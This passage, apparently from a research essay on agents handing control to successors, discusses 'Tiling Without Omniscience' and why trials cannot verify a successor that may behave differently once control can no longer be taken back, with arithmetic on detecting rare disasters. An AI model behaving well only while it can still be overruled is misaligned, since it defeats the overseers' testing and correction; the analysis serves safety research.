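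Irreversible acts are harder still. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, since at any finite time most of the consequences are still to come. *Tiling Without Omniscience* addresses this by assuming Fine-Grained Fairness, which makes the permanent change worth the same as pretending to make it and then doing the act it would have forced, so Alice never has to make the change. The assumption may be reasonable for a single choice, which she can rehearse, but it is less so for a permanent handover to a successor, because in any rehearsal Alice can still take back control, and Bob may behave differently once she can't.

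Even if Bob behaves in the same way, a long trial can miss rare disasters. Suppose leaving the choice to him gains Alice 10 per patient, but he occasionally causes a disaster that loses her 10,000. She should leave it to him only if disasters happen less than once in a thousand patients. If the true rate were one in a hundred, he would still have about a 5% chance of treating 300 patients without a disaster. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in a thousand, she would need about 3,000 patients without one. If a single disaster would end the trial and everything else, she can't run the trial safely at all and has to rely on what she knows about how Bob chooses.
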